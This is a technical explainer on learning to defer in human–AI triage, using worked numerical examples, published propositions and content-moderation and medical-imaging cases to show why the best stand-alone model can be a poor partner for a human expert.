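# Why a model trained to work alone can be suboptimal once an expert takes some of the cases

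## How do a model and an expert share the work of prediction?

In algorithmic triage, a machine-learning model predicts some cases and a human expert predicts the rest. A clinic might let software grade most of its retinal photographs and pass the remainder to an ophthalmologist. Anyone who sets up such a system must choose the model and the rule for who takes which case. Researchers have studied this problem mostly since about 2017, under several names, including "learning to defer" and "learning under human assistance". A central result is that the two choices depend on each other. The model that does best when it must predict every case is often the wrong one to pair with an expert, and the best cases to hand to the expert change with the model.

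### Sharing out the work of moderation

In content moderation, for example, Meta (2026) announced that AI systems would take over more of the review work on its apps, such as repetitive checks of graphic content, while people would keep the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that large language models have already replaced half of the company's human review requests. For some types of content, Meta plans to have AI handle 90% of tasks by the end of 2026.

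Meta employees critical of the change told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both could be right, because a system can do better than people on average and still do much worse on sarcasm or local slang. If someone can identify those posts in advance, people should review them.

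People can review only a limited number of cases, however. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets, a representative sample of one day on Twitter in September 2022. None of the classifiers they tried could separate hateful tweets from the rest without either flagging a lot of harmless material or missing much of the hate. But the best ones ranked tweets well enough that reviewers who read only the top-scoring 3.2 percent would see about half of the hateful tweets. How far down the ranking reviewers get depends on how many reviewers there are. In a simulation with reported staffing levels, review prevented only 24.5 percent of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages.

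### The pieces of the problem

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) puts the problem in a general form. Each case has features x, such as the text of a post, and a true value y, such as the correct label. The *model* m turns x into a prediction m(x). Training picks m from a set of models called the *model class*, such as all straight lines or all settings of the weights in a neural network of a given shape. A *loss* ℓ scores the prediction against the true value. For numbers, the usual loss is the squared error, (prediction − y)². For labels, it may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

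Under *full automation*, the model predicts every case. The *full-automation model* is the member of the class with the lowest average loss over all cases, and ordinary training is meant to find it.

A *triage policy* π, also called a rejector or a deferral rule, sends case x to the expert when π(x) = 1 and leaves it to the model when π(x) = 0. The policy can use only x, because neither the true value nor the expert's answer is known when the case is assigned. The *triage budget* b caps the expert's share of the cases, so E[π(x)] ≤ b, where E is the average over all cases. With b = 0.2 the expert takes at most one case in five, and with b = 1 the expert may take any share of the cases, including all of them.

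The quantity to minimise, over both π and m, is the *system loss*:

L(π, m) = E[(1 − π(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + π(x) · ℓ(h, y)]

Here h is the expert's answer. For any single case, one of the two terms is zero, so only the loss of whichever handles the case, the model or the expert, counts. The model's errors on the expert's cases therefore do not add to the total loss, however large they are. For example, a classifier can be very inaccurate on a tenth of all posts without increasing the total loss if a moderator reads exactly that tenth.

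The formula assumes that either the model or the expert answers each case alone. In many real settings, as Okati and colleagues point out, the expert predicts every case while seeing the model's output. The formula also includes no penalty for using the expert's time, which matters only through b.

### Why the expert is a distribution

Experts disagree with one another, so Okati and colleagues treat h as a random draw from P(h | x), the distribution of answers that experts give to case x. Replacing those answers with their mean, μ(x), would be simpler but would understate the experts' error. Suppose a borderline post deserves a severity score of 0.5, and half of the moderators would give it 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The mean is exactly right, but whichever moderator gets the post is off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. A designer who used the mean would record the moderators' error on such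 posts as 0.

Proposition 1 of Okati and colleagues generalises the point: with squared loss, putting the mean in place of the varied answers gives a biased estimate of the system loss. They derive it from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions. Expanding the square also gives the size of the bias. With x and y held fixed,

E[(h − y)²] = (μ(x) − y)² + Var(h | x)

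because the cross term contains the factor E[h − μ(x)], which is zero. The mean keeps the first part and drops the variance. Over all cases, the system loss comes out too low by E[π(x) · Var(h | x)]. The error arises only on cases that go to the expert, and it is largest where experts disagree most. It also distorts the choice of policy, since contested cases look like better ones to hand over than they really are.

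The result assumes that, given x, the expert's answers vary independently of the true value. This assumption can fail if a moderator can open the whole conversation and learn things that x doesn't contain. Suppose two posts look identical to the system, but one is a violation (y = 1) and the other is harmless (y = 0), and the moderator gets both right. The mean answer is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on each post, but the moderator's actual loss is zero, so using the mean overstates the loss. Whether or not the assumption holds, the loss should be calculated by averaging the losses of the actual answers, not by taking the loss of the average answer.

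This requires data with several human answers per case, which moderation can supply. Okati and colleagues use 24,783 tweets, each labeled by three to five people. They take the most common label as the truth and draw the expert's answer at random from the tweet's labels. If three of five raters agree, the drawn answer is wrong two times in five, although a majority vote would count as right. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses 142,658 comments, each with the fraction of raters who called it toxic. Raters disagree about satire and coded language; for example, 40 percent of those who rated one sarcastic comment called it toxic.

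### From a fixed cost to a fallible expert

Models that can decline to answer are much older than this formulation. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace them to two 1970 papers, one by Chow and one by Hellman. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections, in which a classifier that refuses more of the doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes on the rest. In a common later version, each refusal incurs a fixed loss γ, which replaces the expert's loss ℓ(h, y) in the formula above. The best rule is then to refuse whenever the model's expected loss exceeds γ. This rule does not depend on who handles the refused case, or how well.

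Some rules still assign a constant penalty to sending a case to an expert. Yadav's moderation rule sets the penalty for automatically leaving a comment up or removing it to the share of raters who would object, but uses a constant penalty for escalating the comment to a person. That makes sense if the person's ruling is correct by definition, as Yadav assumes. If the person can be wrong, and more often on some comments than on others, the penalty for escalation should vary with the comment.

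Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the loss of whoever takes it over, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older objective is the special case in which that person's loss is the same on every example. They illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. Under a fixed penalty, the model should hand over the cases where it suspects such a tumour. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting these tumours, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

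Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) made the budget central in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, where they asked how best to allocate limited human effort. Their test case was diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5 percent, and an algorithm that graded every photograph had 4 percent. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the rate to roughly 3.5 percent, even though the algorithm was better than the doctors on average. Part of this gain arose because several doctors could look at each hard photograph once the easy ones were gone, an effect that the system loss above does not include. Raghu and colleagues optimised only who got which case, and kept the prediction model fixed after ordinary training.

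In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) let the model change too. They studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let S be the set of training cases that go to humans. For each S, an explicit formula gives the best weights using only the cases outside S, so moving a case into or out of S generally changes the best weights. Okati and colleagues credit this work with first noting that every triage policy has its own best model. The search is hard because the best S and the best weights depend on each other. De and colleagues proved that the combined problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance of it efficiently. In a sequel, *Classification Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2020) showed that the problem is also NP-hard for a family of classifiers that includes support vector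 machines.

### Separate and joint training

A designer can account for this dependence or ignore it. *Separate training* ignores it. The designer fits the model as if it worked alone, then freezes it and fits a triage policy to it. Hendrickx and colleagues, who call this sequential learning, say it is popular because it works with an already trained model. In *LLM Performance Predictors (2026)*, a recent example from moderation, a second model learns from a language model's output when to escalate a post to a human. The drawback of separate training is that the first model learns from the full dataset, including cases it will never have to answer.

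*Joint training* fits the model and the policy together to lower the system loss. A moderation team using it might find that its moderators are reliable on sarcasm and drop sarcastic posts from the classifier's training data. The resulting classifier might be better at plain abuse and worse at sarcasm than the one the team would have chosen for use alone. Hendrickx and colleagues note that joint training needs an algorithm designed for the particular model and policy, and that it tends to take more computation.

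### A three-group example

The rest of this report uses an example small enough to work by hand, in which each post needs a severity score between 0 and 1 and the posts fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of cases | True value | Expert's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| C | 25% | 1 | 0.30 |

The last column averages over the expert's possible answers, so it already reflects disagreement among experts. The expert predicts well on groups A and B but poorly on C, which might contain severe posts written in coded language.

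The model must output the same number, c, for every case. No one would deploy such a model, but it represents any model class too limited to fit every group at once. The policy can tell the groups apart even though the model cannot. Okati and colleagues similarly consider every possible policy but only a given class of models.

Under full automation, the loss of the model is

0.25 · c² + 0.50 · (c − 0.5)² + 0.25 · (1 − c)² = (c − 0.5)² + 0.125

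This is lowest at c = 0.5, so the full-automation model outputs 0.5 for everything and has a loss of 0.125. The expert alone has a loss of 0.25 · 0.05 + 0.50 · 0.06 + 0.25 · 0.30 = 0.1175. These averages are close, but the errors differ more within each group. The model makes no error on B, where the expert's squared error is 0.06. The model's squared error is 0.25 on both A and C, which is five times the expert's 0.05 on A and slightly below the expert's 0.30 on C.

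## Given a fixed model, which cases should go to the expert?

In the three-group example, the full-automation model does equally badly on groups A and C, but the expert should take only A because the expert does even worse than the model on C. For any fixed model, the best policy is to compare the model's expected loss with the expert's on each case, and give the expert the cases where the model's loss exceeds the expert's by the most. Okati and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.

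### Without a budget

The *loss difference* of model m on case x is

Δ_m(x) = E[ℓ(m(x), y) | x] − E[ℓ(h, y) | x]

Given x, both averages are over the possible true values, and the second is also over the expert's possible answers. A positive difference means that the expert does better on average on cases with this x.

Because a policy can use only x, the system loss splits into two parts:

L(π, m) = E[ℓ(m(x), y)] − E[π(x) · Δ_m(x)]

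The first part is the model's loss under full automation, which the policy cannot change, and the second is the saving from triage. If the expert has unlimited time, the choice for one case does not affect any other, so a designer can maximise the saving one case at a time. Sending a case to the expert (π(x) = 1) adds Δ_m(x) to the average saving, and leaving it to the model (π(x) = 0) adds nothing. The optimal policy for the model therefore sends a case to the expert exactly when Δ_m(x) > 0. When Δ_m(x) = 0, either choice gives the same loss.

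Here are the differences for two of the constant models in the example, the full-automation model (c = 0.5) and a model that outputs 1 for every post:

| Group | Share of cases | Δ when c = 0.5 | Δ when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | +0.20 | +0.95 |
| B | 50% | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| C | 25% | −0.05 | −0.30 |

With c = 0.5, only A should go to the expert, and triage lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.125 − 0.25 · 0.20 = 0.075. With c = 1, the expert should take B as well. The expert is no better at B than before, but the model's error on B has risen from 0 to 0.25. Which posts should go to the expert therefore depends on which model handles the rest. A triage policy made for one of these models would misroute B, which is half of all posts, if it were used with the other.

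The rule does not depend on average performance over all cases. Okati and colleagues prove that the full-automation model benefits from triage whenever the expert has a lower loss than the model on some set of cases that actually occur. In Raghu and colleagues' study of diabetic retinopathy, the algorithm made fewer errors than the doctors overall, but the doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5 percent of the photographs.

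### With a budget

When the expert can take at most a share b of the cases, the natural approach is to rank them by Δ_m and send the highest first, stopping when the budget runs out or Δ_m reaches zero. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for this ranking, using pairs of language models in which the larger model serves as the expert. If a policy sends one request to the larger model and keeps another with a higher expected gain, swapping the two cannot lower the expected accuracy. Repeating such swaps leads to a policy that sends the top-ranked cases.

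Okati and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier instead, which also yields a formula for the cut-off. The idea is to charge a price τ ≥ 0 for every case that goes to the expert, and to credit the policy with τ times the budget. The saving then becomes

E[π(x) · Δ_m(x)] − τ · (E[π(x)] − b) = E[π(x) · (Δ_m(x) − τ)] + τb

For a given price, the cases separate again, and the best choice is to send x to the expert when Δ_m(x) > τ. The resulting value is

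D(τ) = τb + E[max(Δ_m(x) − τ, 0)]

A policy that keeps to the budget never loses by this change, because its credit is at least as large as its charges. So D(τ) is an upper limit on what any such policy can save, whatever the price. The threshold t in the theorem is the price that makes this limit as low as possible. Where D has a slope, the slope is b minus the share of cases with a difference above τ. At the lowest point the two are equal, so exactly a share b of the cases lies above t. If fewer cases than that have a positive difference, D rises from the start and t is 0. Either way, the policy

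π(x) = 1 if Δ_m(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

saves exactly D(t), so no other policy within the budget can do better.

The threshold t, like the differences, depends on the model. With a budget of b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, only a quarter of the posts have a positive difference, so the budget covers them all and t = 0. With c = 1, three quarters of the posts do, which is more than the budget allows, and t rises to 0.19. The threshold is also the rate at which the loss falls as the budget grows, so raising the budget by one percentage point when c = 1 would lower the loss by 0.0019.

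The proof assumes that the expert's loss on a case doesn't depend on how many other cases the expert has already handled. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption. Its policy takes the expert's accumulated workload as an input alongside the image, and its training method uses Lagrange multipliers to keep to the budget. If experts tire, each case sent to them changes the value of sending the next, so the case-by-case argument no longer holds.

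### Ties at the threshold

The example with c = 1 and b = 0.5 also exposes a gap in the theorem. Group A fills half of the budget, which leaves room for another quarter of all posts. Group B makes up half of all posts, and every post in it lies exactly at the threshold of 0.19. The rule as written sends only A, which leaves half of the expert's time unused and gives a loss of 0.1375. Changing "above t" to "at or above t" would send 75 percent of the posts and exceed the budget. The solution is to send all of A and a random half of B, which gives a loss of 0.09.

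A deterministic threshold rule is therefore optimal only if no sizeable group of cases ties at the threshold, or if t is 0, when ties do no harm. Okati and colleagues do not state this condition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) deals fully with ties for classifiers that may decline to answer. Its optimal rule accepts cases below a risk threshold, rejects those above it and randomises at the threshold. The rule needs no randomisation when cases at the threshold have zero probability, as usually happens with continuous features.

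The problem can become much harder if the policy may not randomize. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that finding the best deterministic classifier and policy under a budget is NP-hard when there are finitely many distinct cases and each must go entirely to the expert or entirely to the model. The difficulty is the same as in packing a bag with items of different sizes and values. Suppose the difference on A were 0.30 instead of 0.95. A would still rank above B, but sending A alone would save 0.25 · 0.30 = 0.075, while sending B alone would save 0.50 · 0.19 = 0.095, so taking the top-ranked group first would be a mistake. If the policy may split a group at random, a single threshold is enough again.

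In moderation this seldom matters, because two posts rarely get exactly the same score, and a team can break any tie by post number. It matters more when x is coarse, for example when it is a form with a few tick boxes.

### Why the model's confidence can choose badly

Many systems hand over the cases on which the model is least confident, without comparing the model with the expert. A classifier's confidence is usually the highest probability it gives to any label. Choosing cases this way is convenient because it requires no data about the expert, but for the same reason it cannot account for the expert's errors.

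Even if the full-automation model's confidence perfectly reflected its expected error, the model would be equally unsure about A and C. With a budget of 25 percent, the policy might send C to the expert, for a loss of 0.1375, which is worse than the 0.125 from using no expert. With a budget of 50 percent, it would send both groups, for a loss of 0.0875. The optimal policy reaches 0.075 with half as much expert work.

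*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyzes when it is safe to defer by confidence alone in a cascade, where one classifier answers first and another that needs more compute takes over some of the cases. If the loss only counts right and wrong answers, Δ_m(x) is the second classifier's probability of being right minus the first one's. Confidence ranks cases by the first one's probability alone. The two rankings agree if, for example, the second classifier is equally likely to be right on every case. They can also agree when that likelihood varies, as long as the second classifier's advantage is largest on the cases where the first is least reliable.

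Jitkrittum and colleagues then test three situations in which the rankings come apart:

- **A specialist.** The second classifier learned from all the dog pictures in a large image collection but only a small fraction of the other pictures. The confidence rule kept sending it pictures of other things. Rules that took the specialist's strengths into account did clearly better, whereas for a second classifier trained on everything they offered little gain.
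- **Noisy labels.** Some classes had random labels, so neither classifier could beat chance on them. The confidence rule spent its budget on these hopeless cases.
- **A shift in the data.** Both classifiers trained on data in which most classes were rare, and then faced a test in which all classes were equally common. The larger one coped better with the rare classes, which the first one's confidence did not reveal.

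Human experts can differ from case to case in the same ways. For example, a moderator who speaks only some of a platform's languages is a specialist. Nobody can classify some posts reliably, so sending those to any moderator wastes the moderator's time.

The same problem arises when a small language model can pass questions to a larger one. *Signed Rescue Routing* separates questions where the large model would correct a wrong answer (a rescue) from those where it would replace a right answer with a wrong one (a harm). The expected gain from passing on a question is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm. In a test on multiple-choice questions, the small model alone got 61.8 percent right and the large one 68.9 percent. Sending a quarter of the questions to the large model gave 67.6 percent when they were chosen by expected gain, 66.1 percent when chosen by the small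 model's predicted errors, and 65.2 percent when chosen by its uncertainty. Sending half of the questions, chosen by expected gain, gave 69.4 percent, more than the large model got alone.

The size of these gains is uncertain, however, because some reported figures contradict each other. Wang and colleagues report that 69 percent of the questions sent on at the 25 percent budget were rescues, which would be 17 percent of all questions. But they also report that only 12.4 percent of all questions could be rescued. Their argument for the ranking does not depend on these numbers.

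Confidence can still be a useful signal. Raghu and colleagues found that ranking photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone beat both full automation and using only doctors. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which tests stated confidence in the automated scoring of students' work, adds that routing by confidence helps only if the larger model is meaningfully more accurate on the cases it receives.

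### Estimating the policy for new cases

The optimal policy is a benchmark that nobody can apply directly, because Δ_m(x) for a new post depends on the distributions of true values and expert answers given x, and both are unknown. Past data give only noisy evidence about these distributions, often one true value and one expert answer per post, so a policy for new cases has to generalise from past ones.

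Some errors in the estimate matter more than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, with a fixed price per referral, a wrong decision on a case adds a loss equal to the gap between the case's true difference and that price. The estimate can therefore be rough for posts far from the threshold, where even a large error leaves the decision unchanged, and for posts very near it, where a wrong decision adds little loss.

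In 2019, Raghu and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict the doctors', then ranked photographs by the gap between the two predictions. This gave larger gains than ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty. It also identified a set with no algorithm errors that contained 44 percent of the photographs, compared with 35 percent for uncertainty, although the two methods did about equally well on a second collection with noisier labels. Ranking by the true gap, which requires the correct diagnoses, did much better than either. Part of the shortfall may come from training the second network to predict disagreement among doctors as a measure of their errors, since a photograph that misleads every doctor in the same way would look safe to hand over.

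Another option is to predict the difference between the model's loss and the expert's directly. In one rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues test, each past case gets a score of +1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this score from the model's output probabilities. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average score of cases with the same probabilities, which is the expected difference in loss. This rule did well in the three situations above, but it can overfit. In one version of the dog experiment, it did much better on its training data than on new pictures, although the network had only two small hidden layers.

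Okati and colleagues instead treat the problem as classification. They use the losses that actually occurred to work out which training cases the optimal policy would send to the expert, then train a network to predict that yes-or-no label. They report that the network approximates the optimal policy well in their experiments. But such labels discard information. Suppose four posts look alike, and the expert's loss is lower than the model's by 0.01 on three of them and higher by 0.90 on the fourth. With no budget limit, three of the four labels favour the expert, yet the expert's loss is higher by 0.2175 on average, so the model should keep all such posts. Charusaie and Samadi prove a more general result for right-or-wrong losses: for any deterministic way of producing the labels, there are two populations that yield the same labels but need different policies. In each population, the right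 policy has a loss of at most one third, while the other population's policy has a loss of two thirds.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes the size of the losses into account. The method constructs an imaginary population for the model, in which cases that the model handles well are more common than in reality, and a second one for the expert in the same way. A case should go to the expert if it is much more common in the expert's population than in the model's.

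To build the model's population, they multiply the frequency of each case by exp(−loss/γ), where the loss is the model's expected loss on that case. The number γ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the losses count. The expert's population uses the expert's expected loss. Dividing one weight by the other gives, apart from a constant factor,

exp(−Δ_m(x)/γ)

This ratio falls as the loss difference rises, so sending the cases with the lowest ratios to the expert is the same as using the threshold rule of Theorem 3. For the full-automation model in the example, with γ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.67 on A, 1.11 on C and 1.13 on B, so A goes to the expert first.

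Expected losses are hard to estimate from one label per case, so in practice the method averages exp(−loss/γ) over the observed losses. Each training case appears twice, once labelled "model" with a weight based on the model's loss, and once labelled "expert" with a weight based on the expert's loss. A classifier that learns to predict "model" or "expert" from x alone has in effect learned the ratio. The designer then uses separate validation data to set the cut-off that sends the desired share of cases to the expert, and can change that share later without retraining.

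The practical version no longer matches the optimal ranking exactly. Suppose the loss depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. On one case, the model is right with probability 0.1 and the expert with probability 0.3. On another, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, so the second case gains twice as much from the expert. But with γ = 0.5 the ratios are 0.56 and 0.62, so the practical version would refer the first case before the second. Soen and colleagues prove that using different temperatures for the model and the expert can correct this for right-or-wrong losses, but only for one price per referral at a time. Their main experiments use equal temperatures.

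Those experiments use image classifiers, with another network, usually a larger one, as the expert. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. With noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist expert, the new method usually came first or second, and it consistently beat confidence. Predicting the difference in correctness did better in two of these settings but failed badly in a third, where the expert specialized in some classes of tissue images. Soen and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause.

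## Why can the best stand-alone model be the wrong one to pair with an expert?

Even when each model is used with its optimal triage policy, the full-automation model can have a higher loss than a model that is much worse alone. In the three-group example, the full-automation model (c = 0.5) has a loss of 0.125 alone and 0.075 with its optimal policy. A model that outputs 1 for every post has a loss of 0.375 alone, three times as high. But its optimal policy sends groups A and B to the expert, so the model handles only the posts it scores perfectly. The system loss is then 0.25 · 0.05 + 0.50 · 0.06 = 0.0425.

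### Adding an expert to a finished model

Let m₀ be the full-automation model. By Proposition 2 of Okati and colleagues, m₀ benefits from triage whenever the expert has a lower loss than m₀ on some set V of cases that actually occur.

In the proof, the expert takes exactly the cases in V. This replaces the model's loss on those cases with the expert's lower loss and changes nothing outside V.

The proposition does not account for the budget, which may be too small to send every case in V to the expert. Any positive budget still allows some gain, because V must contain cases on which the expert does better, and a policy can send the expert a random share of those.

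Proposition 2 compares m₀ with an expert to m₀ without one. It therefore supports adding an expert to a finished model, but not the claim that m₀ is the best model to pair with an expert.

### When a different model would do better

Proposition 4 gives a condition under which m₀ is not the best model. It applies to models with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

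Let θ₀ be the parameters of m₀, and let g(x) be the gradient at θ₀ of the model's expected loss on case x. Let π* be the optimal policy for m₀ within the budget. The condition is that the gradients on the cases that go to the expert do not cancel out:

E[π*(x) · g(x)] ≠ 0

If this holds, some other model with its own optimal policy and the same budget has a lower system loss than m₀ with π*.

The proof has four steps:

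1. Since m₀ has the lowest average loss over all cases, that average has no slope at θ₀. The gradients over all cases therefore cancel: E[g(x)] = 0.
2. This sum has one part from the expert's cases and one from the model's. Call the first part G. The second part, E[(1 − π*(x)) · g(x)], must then be −G, which is not zero either.
3. Now hold the policy fixed and change only the model. The expert's part of the system loss stays constant, so the gradient of the system loss at θ₀ is −G. Moving the parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + αG, for a small positive α, changes the system loss by about −α‖G‖², where ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries of G. The new model, m₁, therefore does better than m₀ under the same policy. The budget still holds, because the expert gets exactly the same cases as before.
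4. Finally, choose the optimal policy for m₁. It cannot do worse than π*, which is still available, so the system loss stays below that of m₀ with π*.

The same proof works if the policy splits a tied group at random. Each case then counts in proportion to its chance of going to the expert.

In the example, c is the only parameter, and the squared error (c − y)² has slope 2(c − y). At c = 0.5, the gradients weighted by group size are 0.25 on A, 0 on B and −0.25 on C. They cancel over all posts, as step 1 requires. But the expert takes A, so G = 0.25, and the gradient on the model's own posts is −0.25. Raising c slightly therefore lowers the system loss, for instance from 0.075 to about 0.0726 at c = 0.51.

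A standard inequality also gives a lower bound on the gain. Suppose the gradient of the system loss, with the policy fixed, changes by at most Λ for each unit that the parameters move. A step with α = 1/Λ then lowers the loss by at least ‖G‖²/(2Λ), as long as the step stays within the allowed parameters. In the example Λ is 1.5, so the guaranteed gain is 0.25²/3, about 0.0208. The step takes c from 0.5 to 2/3 and the loss from 0.075 to 0.0542. The expert still handles exactly group A, so this improvement requires no extra expert work.

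### What the proof assumes

Step 1 requires the expected loss to be differentiable and θ₀ to lie in the interior of the parameter space, where the parameters can move a little in every direction. Okati and colleagues do not state the second assumption in the proposition, but their proof also uses it, and the result can fail without it.

For example, suppose the moderation software cannot output a score above 0.4. The best stand-alone model then outputs 0.4, and its optimal policy sends A and C to the expert. The gradients on those groups are 0.20 and −0.30, which do not cancel. Yet no permitted value of c gives a lower system loss than the 0.0925 that this model and policy achieve. A higher score would reduce the loss on group B, which the model still handles, but the limit rules it out.

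Differentiability matters when the loss only counts right and wrong answers. On a finite set of training cases, such a loss stays flat as the parameters change and jumps when an answer flips, so its gradient is usually zero and the condition fails. Designers usually train with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for a loss that is hard to minimise directly. Proposition 4 then applies to the surrogate loss, not to the number of errors.

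In the published proof of Proposition 4, Okati and colleagues instead differentiate the loss of each model under its own optimal policy, so the policy changes along with the model. This requires care when the budget is tight, because the threshold t depends on the model and the loss jumps by t whenever a case crosses it. Their gradient formula leaves out both effects.

The formula is still correct wherever this loss has a gradient. Milgrom and Segal (2002) show in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that at such points one can differentiate the loss as if the optimal choice stayed fixed. But Okati and colleagues do not show that the loss has a gradient at θ₀, and it does not have one everywhere. In the example, it has a kink near c = 0.745, where group B moves from the model to the expert.

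Holding the policy fixed at π* avoids this difficulty. For every model, the loss with its own optimal policy is at most the loss with π*, and the two are equal for m₀. So if the loss with π* falls in some direction away from θ₀, the loss with each model's own optimal policy must also fall in that direction, even if that loss has no gradient at θ₀.

### A test for any model

Okati and colleagues use this fixed-policy argument to prove Proposition 5, which covers every model in the class. If the gradients on the cases that a model keeps under its optimal policy do not cancel, some other pair of model and policy has a lower system loss. The proof is steps 3 and 4 above. Proposition 4 follows because the gradients on the kept cases and the expert's cases are equal and opposite at the full-automation model.

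The best model for triage must therefore balance its errors over the cases it keeps, whereas ordinary training balances them over all cases. Balance on the kept cases is not enough to make a model the best one, however, as three of the constant models show when there is no limit on the expert's share:

| Model output c | Groups that go to the expert | Gradient on the model's cases | Loss alone | System loss |
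|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0750 |
| 2/3 | A | 0 | 0.153 | 0.0542 |
| 1 | A and B | 0 | 0.375 | 0.0425 |

No small change from c = 2/3 lowers the loss, but moving to c = 1 does. We can confirm that c = 1 is the best choice by checking all eight ways to divide the three whole groups between the model and the expert. For each division, the best c is the average true value of the posts the model keeps. The lowest loss is 0.0425, at c = 1, and the next lowest is 0.0542, at c = 2/3.

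In the best pair, though, the expert takes 75 percent of the posts instead of 25 percent. If the expert can take at most 25 or 50 percent, c = 2/3 is the best model. The best model to pair with an expert therefore depends on how much work the expert can do and how well the expert does it.

### When the gradients cancel by chance

The condition in Proposition 4 is sufficient but not necessary, so the full-automation model can be the wrong choice even when the gradients on the expert's cases cancel. An example keeps the same three groups but changes the expert's expected squared errors to 0.05 on A, 0.01 on B and 0.05 on C.

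At c = 0.5, the expert should now take both A and C, where the model's squared error is 0.25. The gradients on these groups are 0.25 and −0.25, so they cancel. The model handles only B, which it predicts perfectly, and the system loss is 0.25 · 0.05 + 0.25 · 0.05 = 0.025. Any small change in c would add errors on B without reducing the loss on A or C.

A large change does help. At c = 1, the expert takes A and B, and the model predicts C perfectly. The loss is 0.25 · 0.05 + 0.50 · 0.01 = 0.0175, which is 30 percent lower.

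This is because the expert is already very good at B. Although B is half of all posts, a perfect model on B saves only 0.50 · 0.01 = 0.005 compared with leaving those posts to the expert, while a perfect model on C saves 0.25 · 0.05 = 0.0125. Gradients describe only small changes around the current model, so they can't be used to detect this difference. As before, the better pair requires an expert who can take 75 percent of the posts. If the expert could take only 50 percent, c = 0.5 would remain the best choice.

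### Capacity spent on the expert's cases

All these examples rely on a model class too limited to fit every case. Ordinary training therefore uses part of the model's capacity on cases the expert will handle, at the expense of the rest. In the first example, the posts in A pull c down and those in C pull it up, so training settles on 0.5. Once the expert takes A, the model no longer needs to fit those posts, but c is still lower than it would be if training had left them out.

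Okati and colleagues illustrate this with 72 artificial cases, each with a single feature x between −3 and 3. The true value follows a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches and a steep one on the other two. Each model in the class is a single S-shaped curve, so none can fit all four stretches. The simulated experts make random errors everywhere, but smaller ones on the steep stretches.

The full-automation model is moderately wrong across much of the range. Its loss is 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 with its optimal triage policy. A model trained for triage is very accurate on some stretches and very inaccurate on others, and its policy sends the inaccurate stretches to the experts, which reduces the loss to 0.0009. If a curve fitted the gentle stretches exactly and experts handled the steep ones, the expected loss would be about 0.00075.

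*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a similar example for classification. The data form two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The classifier must separate the labels with a straight line, which works well in the smaller group but not in the larger one. Training on both groups would probably produce a line that suits neither. Fitting the smaller group alone and sending the larger one to the expert is better.

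An experiment tested the idea on 200 simulated datasets, each with two groups and an expert who classifies one of them as well as possible. The training method has a setting, α, that controls how much weight the classifier gives to fitting examples the expert gets right. With α = 0, the classifier ignores those examples, and the system was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than one with separate training (95 percent confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also roughly matched a benchmark whose classifier trained only on the group the expert was not suited to.

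With α at 0.5 or 1, the advantage over separate training disappeared. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the classifier still trying to fit the expert's cases, when a linear model could not fit both those and its own. This comparison supports the capacity explanation better than the 6.39 points do, because only the weight α changed. However, the simulation was built to suit the argument, and the 6.39 points come from the best of the three settings.

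In the extreme case, a model that is poor alone can be part of a perfect system. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, study data on which a linear classifier and a linear triage policy can together reach zero error, because the human is always right in one region and a line separates the labels everywhere else. A small version has four clusters of posts in order along a single feature:

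| Cluster | Share of posts | True label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | violation | always right |
| 2 | 30% | harmless | always right |
| 3 | 20% | harmless | right half the time |
| 4 | 20% | violation | right half the time |

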